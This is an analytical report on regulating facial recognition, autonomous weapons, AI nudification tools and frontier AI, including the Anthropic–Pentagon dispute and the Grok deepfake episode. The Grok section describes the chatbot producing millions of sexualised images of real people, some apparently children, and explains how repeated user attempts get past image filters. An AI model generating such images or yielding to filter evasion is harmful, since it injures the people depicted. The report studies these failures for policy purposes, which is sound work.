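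A city can switch off its own software but has no authority over the police in the next town. New Orleans had a similar weakness because an outside organisation ran the searches. But once reporters found the requests, the breach was much easier to establish than a failure to corroborate, because nobody had to examine each investigation and decide whether the officer had enough other evidence.

These bans may still have reduced searches despite the evasion, because an officer who has to ask another force for a favour will probably run fewer than one with the software on his own computer. None of the 14 wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list originated with police in San Francisco, Austin or Vermont. This is only weak evidence that the bans work, because most Americans live in places without a ban, so most wrongful arrests would happen there anyway. Nobody seems to have published a count of searches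 before and after a ban, which would show how much it reduced use.

### The case for regulated use

Police argue that a ban would take away a tool they use to solve serious crimes. Federal investigators used facial recognition after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, in an investigation that led to more than 1,200 convictions. Miami's 2,500 searches over four years contributed to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick cited the May 2025 escape of ten prisoners, one of whom Project NOLA's cameras tracked. *Face Value* (Schirm, 2025) reports that the camera network has also helped close major cases and prevent violence.

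The software has also improved, and it performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, but the most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. The same trade publication argues in *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* that officers are mainly at fault. Vernau's arrest supports this, since no improvement in the software would have prevented it.

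These are good arguments for letting police search for faces under some conditions, but the figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The arrest totals don't show how many of the crimes police would have solved without the software. In some of Miami's cases, the victim already knew the suspect, and officers used the software for other purposes, such as finding a social media account. The Capitol investigators gathered a great deal of other evidence, including phone location data, so their success shows what police with ample resources can do when they follow the rule.

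Laboratory tests of facial recognition are also a poor guide to its accuracy in police use. According to Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project, nobody has independently tested the software as police normally use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. Similarly, tests of M85 submunitions on gravel did not predict how many would fail to explode in Lebanon's fields.

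London is the leading example of live scanning by police, who park vans in busy places and check passers-by against a watch list. The city says the scanning has never led to a false arrest since it began in 2016. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects that people the system wrongly matches have to prove who they are. Both statements can be true, because officers can stop someone by mistake without making an arrest.

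The case for regulation depends mostly on whether officers can be made to follow the rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the record shows that they can't, and wants a ban even on accurate systems. But police in Arvada, Colorado, provided documents showing that they had disclosed every use of the technology since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022. Disclosure is easy to check, because a report either mentions the search or does not. It is harder to check whether officers have corroborated a match, because someone has to judge whether the other evidence supports it, and the detective who wants the arrest usually makes that judgement first.

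### Live scanning in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for scanning crowds live than for searching recorded images. Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time systems to identify people at a distance in public places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
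2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. Finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing such use, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case, police can start scanning first and apply within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Police must notify regulators of each use, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based solely on the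 system's output.

Critics call this a conditional permission rather than a ban. National Law Review describes the practices in Article 5 as banned "regardless of safeguards or oversight", but this entry allows live scanning if police meet a list of safeguards. Even when police are looking for one suspect, the cameras scan everyone in the street. The critics are right about any country that passes the law needed to use the exceptions, but elsewhere police cannot lawfully use them, so the ban is complete.

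The EU's conditions are also stronger than the usual American rule in that someone outside the police must approve the search itself. An American detective can normally run a search without asking a judge, and needs a judge's approval only for a warrant. This protection still depends on police giving the court an honest and complete account.

This ban would not cover most of the American cases, because they involved searches of recorded images. The EU treats such searches as a high-risk use, so they are subject to the duties that legislators have postponed.

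Authorities have been able to enforce the ban on live scanning since August 2025, but by early 2026 none had announced any action under it or the other original bans. The Future of Privacy Forum found that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many bodies. Ireland's draft law, for example, divides enforcement of the bans between its financial, employment, media and data protection regulators. The Act's large fines may not deter the police much, since each member state decides how far regulators can fine public bodies.

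## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some navies already have such weapons, including the American Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles on its own because a sailor might react too slowly. AI could also let weapons search a wide area for vehicles or people and attack them without further human action. Armies also use AI to propose targets, which a person then approves or rejects. Requiring this approval is a condition on use, much like requiring a detective to corroborate a facial recognition match, but a careless approval can kill the wrong person within minutes.

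The parties to the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014. More than twelve years later they still have no rules on them.

### What the main groups want

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013, originally wanted a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The coalition and Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, now ask for a treaty that would ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target people. The treaty would require meaningful human control over all other systems.

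Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, and that when it kills the wrong person it is unclear whether to blame the commander, the operator or the maker. They also think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if it never hits the wrong target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act at the CCW's November conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

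Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and permits the rest under conditions. It would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. An army could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The army would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, keep the weapons away from civilians, and have someone able to intervene and switch them off. The ICRC repeated its call for human control during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

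Many governments favour some form of this two-tier approach, though they disagree about which weapons to ban and which to regulate. The campaigners now also propose two tiers, so in practice they and the ICRC want much the same treaty.

The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty. Both maintain that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that each government should apply it through its own rules and weapons reviews. In earlier rounds of the talks, American officials also argued that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. In 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which states could endorse without taking on legal duties.

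### The American directive

The best-known national rules are in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can also exercise this judgement in advance, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch the weapon, so the directive does not require somebody to approve every attack.

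A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass through four stages. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, describes the two approvals, and the directive covers testing and use.

1. Before formal development starts, three senior officials must approve the system: the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Engineers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the system. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further instructions.
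3. Before the armed forces field the weapon, senior officials must approve it again. At this stage the head of acquisition replaces the head of research.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Most of these requirements concern the weapon's design, so officials can enforce them before any soldier has it. That makes them more promising than a rule about fencing minefields. But the senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, or to supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the review for "urgent military need". The Pentagon's needs would be most urgent in a war, so the review may be weakest when soldiers are most likely to use the weapons.

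Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. The trade publication Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or any that qualified had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

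Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the review, giving its reasons, the system involved and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The committees should learn when officials skip the review, though the public may not.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. One stated aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

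In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or gave commanders less chance to exercise judgement. The memorandum also called for adopting AI "responsibly", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. A revision could therefore be sensible.

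A policy of this kind is weak because it lasts only as long as the government wants it to, as Biden's policy on landmines did. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a Senate bill, would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could not rewrite them alone.

### Lewis's case for following the mine rules

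When Stop Killer Robots began its campaign, its supporters pointed to the Mine Ban Treaty as the model. In *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Lewis (2015) argued that states should instead copy Amended Protocol II, the 1996 rules that permit mines under conditions.

He argued that mines and autonomous weapons have much in common. Both can kill without further human input once someone activates them, and both operate within limits a commander sets, such as the area where soldiers lay the mines or the zone a drone may search. Their danger to civilians also depends on technical features, such as a mine's self-destruct fuse or a drone's camera, so rules can specify those features.

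Lewis thought autonomous weapons were easier to regulate than mines because an army could probably track one and switch it off remotely, so it would be less likely to go on killing people after a war. Its software might also learn to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a mine cannot do.

Lewis's proposed rules would depend on the weapon's abilities, the surroundings, the enemy and how closely humans supervised the weapon. A robotic submarine in an empty stretch of sea would be lawful. A weapon in a crowded city would need much better targeting, and he suggested making such use illegal until the technology improved. Rules might be stricter where enemy fighters wore no uniforms, and more lenient where an operator watched constantly and could cancel an attack. A commander who knowingly sent a weapon with poor targeting software into a city would face punishment, as would one who recklessly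 ordered artillery fire there.

Lewis also argued on political grounds that partial compliance with a rule is better than a ban that influential states refuse to sign. The United States, China, Russia and India refused to join the mine ban but, according to Lewis, generally complied with the 1996 rules. He acknowledged in a footnote that some states had broken them.

Whether he is right depends on how far armies comply. Suppose armies responsible for 90 per cent of autonomous weapon use accept a set of conditions. If they follow the conditions 60 per cent of the time, and doing so prevents half the harm, the conditions prevent 27 per cent of the total harm (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). A ban that is fully obeyed, but only by armies responsible for 20 per cent of use, prevents 20 per cent. If armies follow the conditions only 40 per cent of the time, the conditions prevent 18 per cent, slightly less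 than the ban.

Lewis's evidence on compliance is thin. In a footnote, he relies on a 2013 book by Alan Bryden, which found that members of both the mine ban and the 1996 rules (Amended Protocol II) mostly complied with the letter of their obligations. That finding does not favour conditions over a ban, and a state can keep to the letter of weak rules while civilians are still hurt. India and Pakistan were bound by Amended Protocol II when they mined their border in 2001 and 2002, with far more casualties than in their earlier wars.

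Lewis also set aside the view that it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill. He thought this objection is much weaker if responsible use of the weapons would reduce suffering. Someone who holds this view would reject even a well-regulated autonomous weapon, however good its record.

### Whether the earlier bans are a good model

In *An Agenda for Action*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic proposed that willing states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as states had done for mines and cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions supports their argument because its negotiators shared a purpose, had a deadline and did not need unanimous consent.

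Those negotiators also started work before they had settled exactly what to ban. Their example weakens the objection that talks on autonomous weapons should not go ahead because nobody has agreed on a definition.

Rosert and Sauer doubt that the comparison works, even though they see advantages in leaving the CCW. A mine is an object that an army can count, photograph and destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon. A pilot might fly a drone in the morning, and the same drone might choose its own targets in the afternoon. Rosert and Sauer therefore think the campaign was wrong to treat "killer robots" as a category of weapon, like mines. They recommend a general duty to keep humans in control of the use of force.

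They also advise campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might one day disprove it. Such technology would not answer the objection that a machine should not decide who dies.

The objection about function seems right, and it makes any treaty harder to enforce. An inspector can recognise a banned cluster munition by examining it, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person chose its last target. Lewis cites scholars who noted in 2014 that an army could switch off the human override, which would make it hard to enforce either a ban on autonomous weapons or a rule requiring a minimum level of human control.

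A duty of human control would therefore avoid the problem of defining the weapon, but as a condition on use, it would raise the usual doubts about whether soldiers would comply.

### Whether people really check the targets

Having a person in the firing process does not guarantee a useful check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

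The most disputed recent evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that assessed which Palestinians were likely to be militants. The investigation drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that an internal check of several hundred names had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly confirming that the person was a man.

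If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking whether a target was male would have caught very few of the errors. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take that officer more than 18 years. This helps explain why an army in a hurry might shorten the check. The army did not attack all 37,000 people marked, however.

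The Israeli army denied the central claims in a statement published by The Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that army rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but the army could have had the rule it described while some officers ignored it, as happened with its 2006 order on cluster munitions. The six officers were anonymous, which makes their claims hard to test, and they may not have seen how other units worked. The army holds better evidence, since targeting software can easily record how long a reviewer keeps a file open, but it has not published such records.

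A proper check can catch a targeting mistake, as one officer described to the Associated Press in February 2025. He said that the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet labelled "finals" in Arabic, which he realised was a list of at least 1,000 school students taking exams. In another case, someone checking a machine translation initially missed an error that could have put people on a target list for talking about payments.

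Official findings have not settled the matter. In November 2024 a UN committee on Israeli practices criticised the army's use of AI targeting "with minimal human oversight", but it could not examine the army's records because Israel does not cooperate with it. No government appears to have published a finding in 2025 or 2026 on how often its officers carried out the required checks. A treaty banning autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Lavender, because a person formally makes the final decision.

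### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set conditions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms allowed many military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but prohibited two: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company enforced these limits through its contracts and through safeguards built into Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

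In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on the 26th, saying the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

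Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He had offered to help improve its reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. The limit on autonomous weapons was therefore more like a moratorium than a permanent ban.

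He objected to domestic surveillance on principle and did not think legality was a sufficient safeguard. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A clause permitting any lawful use would have allowed this, as well as any autonomous weapon that satisfied Directive 3000.09. Anthropic therefore wanted a categorical ban where the government had only a conditional safeguard.

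The Pentagon argued that the military should decide how to use a product within the law, and that a supplier's restrictions could endanger operations. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the department, not to companies. But Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was concerned that Anthropic might make its software stop working. He cited the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards, and an episode in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

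On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had used two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked most of the government's measures |
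| April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The September ruling concerned a 2018 procurement security law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

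Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions for ever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

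Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and other deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The case shows that a software supplier has more power to enforce conditions than a weapons supplier. The United States could do little about the cluster munitions it had already delivered to Israel, whereas Anthropic can train its next model to refuse a task. The appeals court treated that power as a security risk. If the ruling stands, companies that sell AI to the Pentagon will find it dangerous to insist on conditions the Pentagon dislikes. A government can have good reasons to refuse to buy a product with such conditions, but the US government could have done so by ending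 the contract.

Anthropic's limits were also fairly narrow. Amnesty International blamed the United States for a 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which it said killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that doing so would not have violated the company's limits. Those limits covered weapons that remove people from targeting altogether. They did not ensure that a person who approved a target examined it carefully, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone did.

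The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

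### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of experts had spent three years preparing elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that this work could become the basis of a future agreement.

Halfway through the week of talks, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the major arms producers that opposed it. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

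The parties agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to a Reuters report carried by The News International (*'Killer robots'*, 2026). The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, considered the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

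Any party to the CCW can still block an agreement in 2028. Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside it. Those talks would start with more support than the mine ban had in October 1996, when only about 50 governments publicly favoured it. But many of the 98 states want to ban some systems and set conditions on others, so they would still have to agree on which ones to ban.

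The conference also tested Lewis's prediction that major powers would accept regulation more readily than a ban. The leading proposals would have permitted many autonomous weapons under conditions, but the United States and Russia still refused to be legally bound. They may accept something weaker by 2028, and the American directive shows that a government can adopt conditions without a treaty.

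## AI tools that make sexual images of real people

Britain and the European Union have acted much faster against AI tools that make sexual images of real people than states have on autonomous weapons. In late December 2025 the chatbot Grok began producing huge numbers of these images on X, Elon Musk's social network. By July 2026 Britain and the EU had both passed laws against the tools themselves.

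The user gives the software a photograph of a clothed person, and it returns a picture with the same face on an invented body that is naked or in a sexual pose. Apps built solely for this are known as nudification apps. A general image editor can do it too, because it uses the same abilities to show a shopper in a new coat. In both cases, it must replace the clothes and keep the face recognisable.

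### Filters and penalties for users

Makers of general image tools usually forbid sexual images of real people in their terms of service and try to block them. They can remove sexual images from the model's training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or check what the user types and the finished picture before anyone sees it. These design safeguards were largely voluntary until 2026, and a company selling a nudification app has no reason to adopt them.

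The law focused on users. Britain made it a crime in 2023 to share a sexual deepfake without consent, and in 2025 it also criminalised making or requesting one, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The EU classified non-consensual sharing as a crime in 2024, as Newswav's *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes* reports, but gave member states three years to put this into national law.

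Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill* records that Britain's new offences became law in June 2025 but took effect only on 6 February 2026, a few weeks too late to apply to the Grok episode.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Musk's company xAI develops Grok and has built it into X. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter real photographs with a short written instruction, such as "put her in a bikini". Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children, and that Grok posted the results publicly. In one case, Grok altered a schoolgirl's selfie to show her in a bikini.

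The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

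With a sample this large, chance could change the overall total by only about 1 per cent. The figure for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" adds more uncertainty than chance does. The total includes people in bikinis as well as nudes, and it does not show how many of the people were real or had agreed to the images, but it leaves out anything users made privately in Grok's separate app. The New York Times did its own analysis and, like the Center, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

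X added safeguards in stages. On 9 January it limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images, but paying users could still use it to undress a classmate. After 14 January, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people.

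These delays are harder to excuse than most of the failures in minefields. An engineer under fire may have no time to put up a fence, but X could have tested its restrictions before it released the feature. It introduced the restrictions within 16 days once governments and the public objected. Nobody seems to have published a count showing how well they worked.

Governments also responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia said they would block Grok, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. The solicitor Helen Holder writes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation.

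The episode also showed the limits of removing images on request. Britain's new law gives platforms up to 48 hours to take down an intimate image after someone reports it, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. At its average rate, Grok would have produced about 550,000 more sexualised images in that time.

### The EU ban

When the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in late 2025, it did not plan to change the Act's list of banned practices. Several governments and groups in the European Parliament suggested doing so while the amendments were under discussion. Belgium supported a Spanish proposal for a ban but did not want it to delay the rest of the package, according to drafting comments from the Council of the European Union. Negotiators reached a deal on the ban on 7 May 2026, as reported in Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes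 deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*.

The final text, which the European Union adopted in July, adds two entries to Article 5. One covers realistic pictures, recordings and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

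The entries do not ban every system capable of making such material. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the material.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report.

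The first rule is close to a categorical ban, although an app for making intimate images can be legal if it reliably obtains and records the consent of the person shown. The second is a safeguard, since a general image editor stays legal as long as its maker has adequate filters, but it carries the penalties of a ban. Under the amendments, the ban should also not prevent providers from developing the technical capability itself.

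Grok's editing feature would probably have broken the second rule, at least where the results showed nudity. Users obtained huge numbers of these pictures with one-line requests, and the company took more than two weeks to add technical restrictions. But the rule on adults covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so many of the bikini images behind the scandal would have been legal under it. They might still have broken other laws, such as data protection laws.

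### The British offence

Section 99 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The images are "purported" because they only appear to show the person's body. In Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers traced the offence to their strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords.

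A court decides what the tool was for by asking what a reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances. This should protect the maker of an ordinary photo editor, but a company that advertises its editor with images of undressed celebrities could be guilty regardless of its terms of service. The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent.

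| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Tools built for the purpose | Banned, unless they reliably establish consent | Illegal, unless the accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| General image tools | Banned if the images are foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Illegal only if a reasonable person would think the supplier meant them for this use |
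| Maximum penalty | €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | Three years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Who can be punished | Providers, and deployers who use a system for this purpose | Makers and suppliers, including directors who consented |

A separate provision, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime even to possess a tool made for producing child abuse images. It had not come into force by July 2026.

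### Why a ban on one capability becomes a duty to have safeguards

A ban on every system able to digitally undress someone would have covered most good image editors. The EU text lists several legal uses that need similar abilities, including virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations. Legislators therefore had to distinguish systems by their purpose or their safeguards, and both laws use a mix of the two.

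Here, as in the negotiations on cluster munitions, it is difficult to decide how reliable a safeguard has to be. The EU text sets no maximum failure rate. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If X had used a filter that stopped 99 per cent of the requests that succeeded, Grok would still have made about 30,000 sexualised images in 11 days.

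Users can also try repeatedly to get past a filter, whereas each submunition is used only once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 69 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn which wording works and share it. This is probably why the EU rule requires providers to correct misuse as well as prevent it.

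A flexible standard has advantages. Filters improve, so a fixed figure would soon be too lenient, and a small company might not be able to afford the tests to prove that it met one. But the state of the art depends largely on what the leading companies choose to do. If they all have weak filters, a regulator will find it harder to show that one company's filter is inadequate. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines about how the bans work, so companies already have to meet the standard before the guidelines are final.

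### Open-weight models

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer cannot see what users do with such a model, and users may be able to remove its filters. A duty to prevent misuse is therefore much easier to meet for a company like X, which runs the model on its own machines.

While the amendments were under negotiation, the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned legislators not to endanger open-source development by overregulating. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) asked for reasonable safeguards with continuous monitoring and mandatory consent from any real person shown.

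The final text partly addresses this concern. Safeguards have to be reasonable for the system, and what a provider must do about later misuse depends on how it released the model. A developer is not responsible for pictures that users can make only after significant technical modification. The text does not define "significant", so it is unclear whether disabling a filter, which may take a single line of code, would count.

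Someone who modifies an open model and offers it to others as a nudification tool would fall under both laws. The British offence expressly covers adapting a tool, and its definition of a "thing" includes information in electronic form. The laws are harder to apply to someone who modifies a model at home and keeps it. The AI Act does not cover purely personal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, so the EU ban on using these systems does not apply to a teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph for himself. Punishing him is left to national criminal law, but the tool's supplier still has to meet its own duties.

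### Makers in other countries

A nudification app needs no office or factory in the country where its victims live. British law applies to British nationals and companies even when they act abroad, but a foreign developer who never visits Britain has little reason to fear a British court. The EU can fine a foreign company that offers a banned system in Europe, but it may be unable to collect from an anonymous app maker.

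Regulators can instead press the companies that bring users to the apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. The British offence exempts companies that only host such a tool if they remove it promptly once they know about it. Removing an app from the main stores would deter many casual users, though not determined ones.

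European companies can also still sell banned systems outside the EU. In *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the EU for leaving this gap. EDRi accepts that the harm is real but argues that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. Legislators defended the speed on the grounds that the apps were spreading and victims were suffering serious and lasting harm. The export gap suggests that a slower process might have produced a better text.

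### Enforcement so far

National authorities share enforcement of the EU ban with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems built into very large platforms, probably including Grok on X. The office can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

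The EU ban has been in force for only a few days, so it is too early to judge its effect. The British offence has applied since June, but there appear to be no published figures on prosecutions or on how many people still use the tools.

Outsiders can test these safeguards more easily than most others in this field. A regulator can ask a volunteer for a photograph, request a nude version from each popular image editor, and record how many produce one. Researchers could also repeat the Center's random sample of Grok's public images. Tests involving images of children are legally riskier. However, the EU text allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, and the British offence on intimate images has a defence for Ofcom's staff.

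## Company safety conditions and the call to prohibit superintelligence

Companies that develop the most capable AI models write many of their own safety conditions. They typically name some dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise tests and safeguards for any model that has them. Critics of this approach want governments to prohibit the most powerful AI until scientists agree that developers can build it safely.

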